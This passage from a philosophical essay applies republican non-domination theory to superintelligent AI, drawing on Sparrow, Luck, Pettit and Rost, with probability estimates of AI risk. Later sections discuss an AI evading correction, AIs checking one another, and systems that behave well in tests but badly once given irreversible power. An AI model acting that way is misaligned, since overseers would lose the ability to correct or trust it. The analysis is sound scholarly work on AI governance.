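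The comparison with pets also makes the AI's power seem worse than it might be, because pets have owners. An AI could be as strong as Kramer's gentle giant without owning anyone or giving anyone orders. Kolodny's idea of inferiority may not explain what remains of the objection, since, according to Pettit, he holds that people can be subordinate only to other natural persons. If people would still object to living near such an AI, republicans could say that the objection is to its power, while a probabilist would suspect that these people did not really believe it was safe.

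Sparrow's practical advice concerns a system that does not exist yet. Pettit's bounded probabilism discounts potential powers, so until a superintelligence is built, republicans also have to consider how likely it is to be built. Suppose a research programme has a 20 per cent chance of producing one, which would then have a one in a thousand chance of turning against people. A probabilist gives the danger a weight of 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002, while a republican gives the prospect of domination a weight of 0.2. The republican has much more reason to stop the programme, but could still decide that the benefits were worth the risk. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets.

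### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, published online in January 2024 and in print in 2025. Luck explains why the best case matters by comparing AI research to boarding a plane. We accept a small chance of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was to survive a hijacking, we would not need to know the odds to refuse to board. Similarly, if even a friendly AI would be a disaster, we need not work out how likely an AI is to be friendly.

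Luck then applies Sparrow's reasoning to God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. So we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. God could interfere in our choices, and we could neither control him nor remove him.
4. So God would dominate us, however good he was.
5. So we should not want God to exist.

Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God always knows what is best and has no irrational impulses, so he is also perfectly good. He need never intervene in the world, as long as he could. According to Luck, Sparrow's arguments all apply to this God. He might consult us, but we could not overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must therefore reject one of the premises.

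Someone who would not like God to exist can accept the conclusion. Sparrow might also try to exempt God on the grounds that a being who is good by nature cannot want to do wrong. Sparrow already accepts that we would be free if an AI could never want to act against our interests. But doing right does not always serve humanity's interests. God might flood the world because that was the right thing to do, and we could not stop him. The comparison therefore works for a God who would put what is right before what is good for us.

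Luck also draws on a remark in *Republicanism*. After describing the institutions of a free republic, Pettit worried that human beings might not be able to sustain them, and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore conflict with Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be rhetorical. Either way, it gives Luck little support, because Pettit was asking who would be reliable enough to run a system of checks on power. He did not suggest that people would be free without the checks if their rulers were good enough.

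### Domination for the right reasons

Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and that we would lose freedom, but he denies that this must be bad. In one of his examples, humanity uses a superintelligence to develop technologies that gradually corrupt people. They become so decadent, and so afraid of losing their luxuries, that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten them. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

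Luck concludes that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as people can have while something with the right motives can still stop them when it should. Such a power would not stop every wrong. It might leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly, but it would stop one who burned a child with a cigarette. Luck finds support in Gheaus's argument that removing all domination from child-rearing would be too bad for children.

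Luck's story of the aliens shows that it can be good for someone to stop us from doing something terrible. Republicans already agree, since they want laws against murder. They object to uncontrolled power, and Luck does not consider a future in which the AI could stop the attack only under rules that people had made and could enforce. He could reply that the people in his story would have repealed the rules before attacking. This is a good reply, because a safeguard that people can repeal does little to protect others from them. A milder form of the same problem arises when a constitutional court protects a minority against a majority that could change the constitution.

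Luck's argument does not support the view that domination is only a matter of probable interference. The AI in his better future does interfere, and it might have been certain to do so from the moment people planned the attack. A probabilist would have to count this as a loss of freedom for the attackers, and could only add that the loss was worth it. Luck thinks domination is acceptable when the dominator acts for the right reasons, however likely it is to act. He is not very confident that a real superintelligence would meet this condition.

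### "Will not", "would not" and "cannot"

Calling an AI reliably benevolent may mean that it will not interfere, that it would not interfere even if conditions changed, or that it cannot interfere. Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity supply and some residents want to hold political meetings. The table gives the verdicts on each claim, considering only the danger from the AI.

| Claim | Why nobody loses their electricity | Probabilist | Republican |
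|---|---|---|---|
| It will not interfere | Nobody holds a meeting that it would object to | Much less free, if it would probably cut off anyone who did | Unfree |
| It would not interfere, even if conditions changed | It would leave every meeting alone, whoever held it | Free, or very nearly | Unfree |
| It cannot interfere | It has no connection to the switches | Free | Free |

The prediction that the AI will not interfere may come true because the residents are too cautious to provoke it. Carter and Kramer count the meetings that the AI would have prevented. A long record without interference would therefore not satisfy them or Pettit.

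Designers who claim that their AI would not interfere under changed conditions have to say which conditions they mean. Suppose it would leave all meetings alone in normal times, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it would ban them in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency this year is 2 per cent, a probabilist puts the danger at 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 per cent. A republican would focus on the 30 per cent, however unlikely an emergency is.

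The designers might reduce that figure to zero for every emergency they could think of. The AI's good conduct would then survive changes in its circumstances, giving the residents the kind of security Pettit thinks we get from someone who loves us. But he would say the AI still allowed the meetings at its own discretion. The two sides therefore disagree about the second row for the same reason they disagree about the kindly master.

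They agree about the third row, but an AI with no connection to the switches could not cut off the supply to a burning house. The residents might instead let it switch off a building only with the consent of a board that they elect. The AI could deal with most emergencies but could not silence a meeting by itself. If the limits hold, republicans need not choose between giving an AI unlimited power and giving it none.

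### Is a fixed will an inability?

Sparrow's exception is harder to place in the table. He imagines an AI that has the means to cut people off but could never want to use them against us. One common test of whether someone is able to do something is whether they would succeed if they tried. By this test the AI is able to cut people off, because the means would work.

The test has exceptions. An unconscious woman would have to be awake to try to run, and if she tried, she would succeed. But she is unable to run while she is unconscious. Perhaps an AI that could never want to harm us is similarly unable to harm us.

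But the same reasoning would apply to people. Sparrow doubts that something with built-in limits on its desires could be an agent at all. Luck answers that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. A master might be just as incapable of wanting to interfere with his slave. If this counts as an inability, he does not dominate the slave, and republicans lose the extreme version of their favourite example. If it doesn't, an AI with a fixed will still dominates us, and Sparrow has to give up his exception.

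Republicans might escape this dilemma by asking who controls the limits. A slave has no say in whether the master keeps his convictions, but people could design an AI's limits, inspect them and repair them if they weakened. This difference in control explains why the AI might leave people free when the master does not. But it also implies that an AI that had developed the same fixed will by chance would dominate people, even though it was no more capable of wanting to harm them. A probabilist does not have to draw this distinction, because the chance of harm would be the same in both cases.

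### Systems without a will

On Pettit's account, an AI that is not an agent cannot dominate anyone. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use this point to defend automated systems that apply the law. They note that a police officer who may search anyone under "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of discretion, even in a democracy. An automated system would apply the same rule to everybody. It has no will or intentions, so nobody's fate would depend on its mood or on showing it enough respect.

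This seems right about a camera that issues traffic fines, but it is less convincing about a superintelligence. In his 2026 paper, Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents, such as a local council, can make plans for new situations, while others, such as a team of lifesavers, only have a ready-made plan for each of a few situations. Pettit thinks both kinds of group can dominate people. An AI that could plan for new situations would seem to be an agent by this definition, even if it had no feelings or consciousness.

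A system that lacks a will can still transmit the will of the people who set it up. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm would merely transmit the bankers' will if customers could not challenge its decisions and the public had no control over it. Even then, they see some advantage in general rules that officials fix in advance, because people know what to expect. But they hold that automation reduces domination only under further conditions, such as that the people's representatives introduce the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that its designers let it consider only factors everyone could accept.

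### Who could change the system?

The same question arises about a superintelligence with a will of its own. Suppose one company can retrain the AI that runs the city's electricity, so the AI's will stays fixed only until someone at the company decides to change it. The residents then depend on the company as well as the AI, just as a slave would be in a chemist's power as well as his master's if the chemist had a pill that could make the master cruel.

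Suppose there is a one in a million chance each year that the AI will turn against the residents by itself, and a one in a hundred chance that the company will retrain it to serve its own ends. The total risk is almost exactly 1 per cent a year, and it would hardly change if engineers made the AI a hundred times more reliable. A probabilist should therefore worry mainly about the company. A republican should worry about the company too, even if its directors were as benevolent as the AI.

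Recent republican work on existing AI reaches a similar conclusion. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the developers and deployers of AI systems in fields such as healthcare have uncontrolled power over the people affected. They make decisions that affect everyone else, wider social structures make it hard for others to challenge them, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a system whose workings are obscure. Maas doubts that better explanations of how a system works would be enough to change this. *Digital Domination* adds that technology companies work across borders and innovate faster than states can regulate them.

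Designers can try to rule out such interference. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) considers the worry that personal AI advisers might help powerful people manipulate the advisers' users. He replies that his proposed design should exclude third-party interference if companies honour it, but a republican will ask who could make a company do so.

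If nobody could retrain the AI, the company would no longer be a danger, but then the AI itself would hold the power and nobody could correct its mistakes. So it seems either the AI or the people who can change it must have power over everyone else. When the powerful are human officials, republicans answer this problem by giving citizens shared control over them. Whether this would work for a superintelligence depends on whether citizens could actually use their control.

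Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines an AI with a limited constitutional role, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions may override or dissolve the arrangement, and they must renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. Even so, the people subject to it would need to understand its decisions well enough to know when to object, and they would need the practical ability as well as the legal right to overrule it.

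For example, politicians understand less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Each of these checks can work when another fails. Rost argues that if an AI far surpassed everyone who supervised it, the checks would all weaken together, because each depends on the supervisors' ability to judge the AI's work. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but here the problem would come from the difference in ability itself.

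Rost thinks the AI would accept correction only if it valued being corrected, was designed so that it could not avoid correction, or was too weak to avoid it. A superintelligence is by assumption not too weak, and nobody has yet shown how to design such a capable system so that it cannot avoid correction. People would therefore have to rely on the AI's values, which Pettit says free people should not have to do. Rost adds that the AI might reason its way to endorsing correction, but people would then be relying on it to keep reasoning that way.

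Rost also suggests that several AIs might check one another. This could make a disaster less likely, but people might still be dominated, like Simpson's slave of three benevolent masters. AIs with similar training might also fail in similar ways.

The conclusion that no institution could control such an AI depends partly on how Rost and Sparrow describe the AI. Rost supposes that it surpasses every human institution across a broad range of tasks, and Sparrow assumes that it could defeat any attempt to limit it. But an AI could be more intelligent than any human without having more power. For example, it could give better advice than any human about the electricity supply while a resident still had to operate the switch by hand. Whether people could maintain such an arrangement is partly an empirical question, which can't be settled by defining superintelligence.

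### How close to certainty can the evidence come?

The philosophical dispute concerns an AI whose good conduct is practically certain. Suppose engineers test a system 3,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If it had a probability p of failing each time, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the engineers can be 95 per cent confident, in the statistical sense, that the system fails less than once in a thousand trials. At that limit, a system that makes a thousand decisions a day would still fail once a day on average. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the engineers would need about three million trials without a failure.

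A lasting change for the worse would be more serious than a single bad decision. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that the AI permanently lost its benevolence, the chance that this happened at some point in a century would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. To keep the risk over a century below 0.1 per cent, people would need a yearly risk of about one in 100,000. Someone who wanted to establish this by observation alone would need roughly 300,000 independent years of operation without a failure. Running 300,000 copies for one year would not be a substitute, since they would share any fault in their design.

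The calculation for the century assumes a new risk each year, as with a moody master. If the AI's character is fixed but unknown, the risk does not build up, but we may learn less from ordinary tests than their number suggests. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a system would behave badly if it had power that nobody could take back, and that good and bad systems would behave equally well in every test without such power. Passing 3,000 tests, or three million, would leave the chance at 1 per cent. A decisive test would require giving the system that power, and so taking the risk the engineers wanted to measure.

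Engineers might instead examine how a system works, as they do when they inspect a bridge. According to Rost, current methods can pick out individual features inside large models but do not explain the models' decisions. Better methods could provide stronger evidence than any number of trials. For now, the claim that an AI would be as reliable as the master in Pettit's example is an assumption, so a probabilist also has good reason to demand protection from such an AI.

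A company might also decide not to release a new model after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authority. A probabilist could welcome the decision because it made harm less likely. But if nobody outside the company could have forced it to withhold the model, a republican would say that the public was still relying on the company's goodwill.
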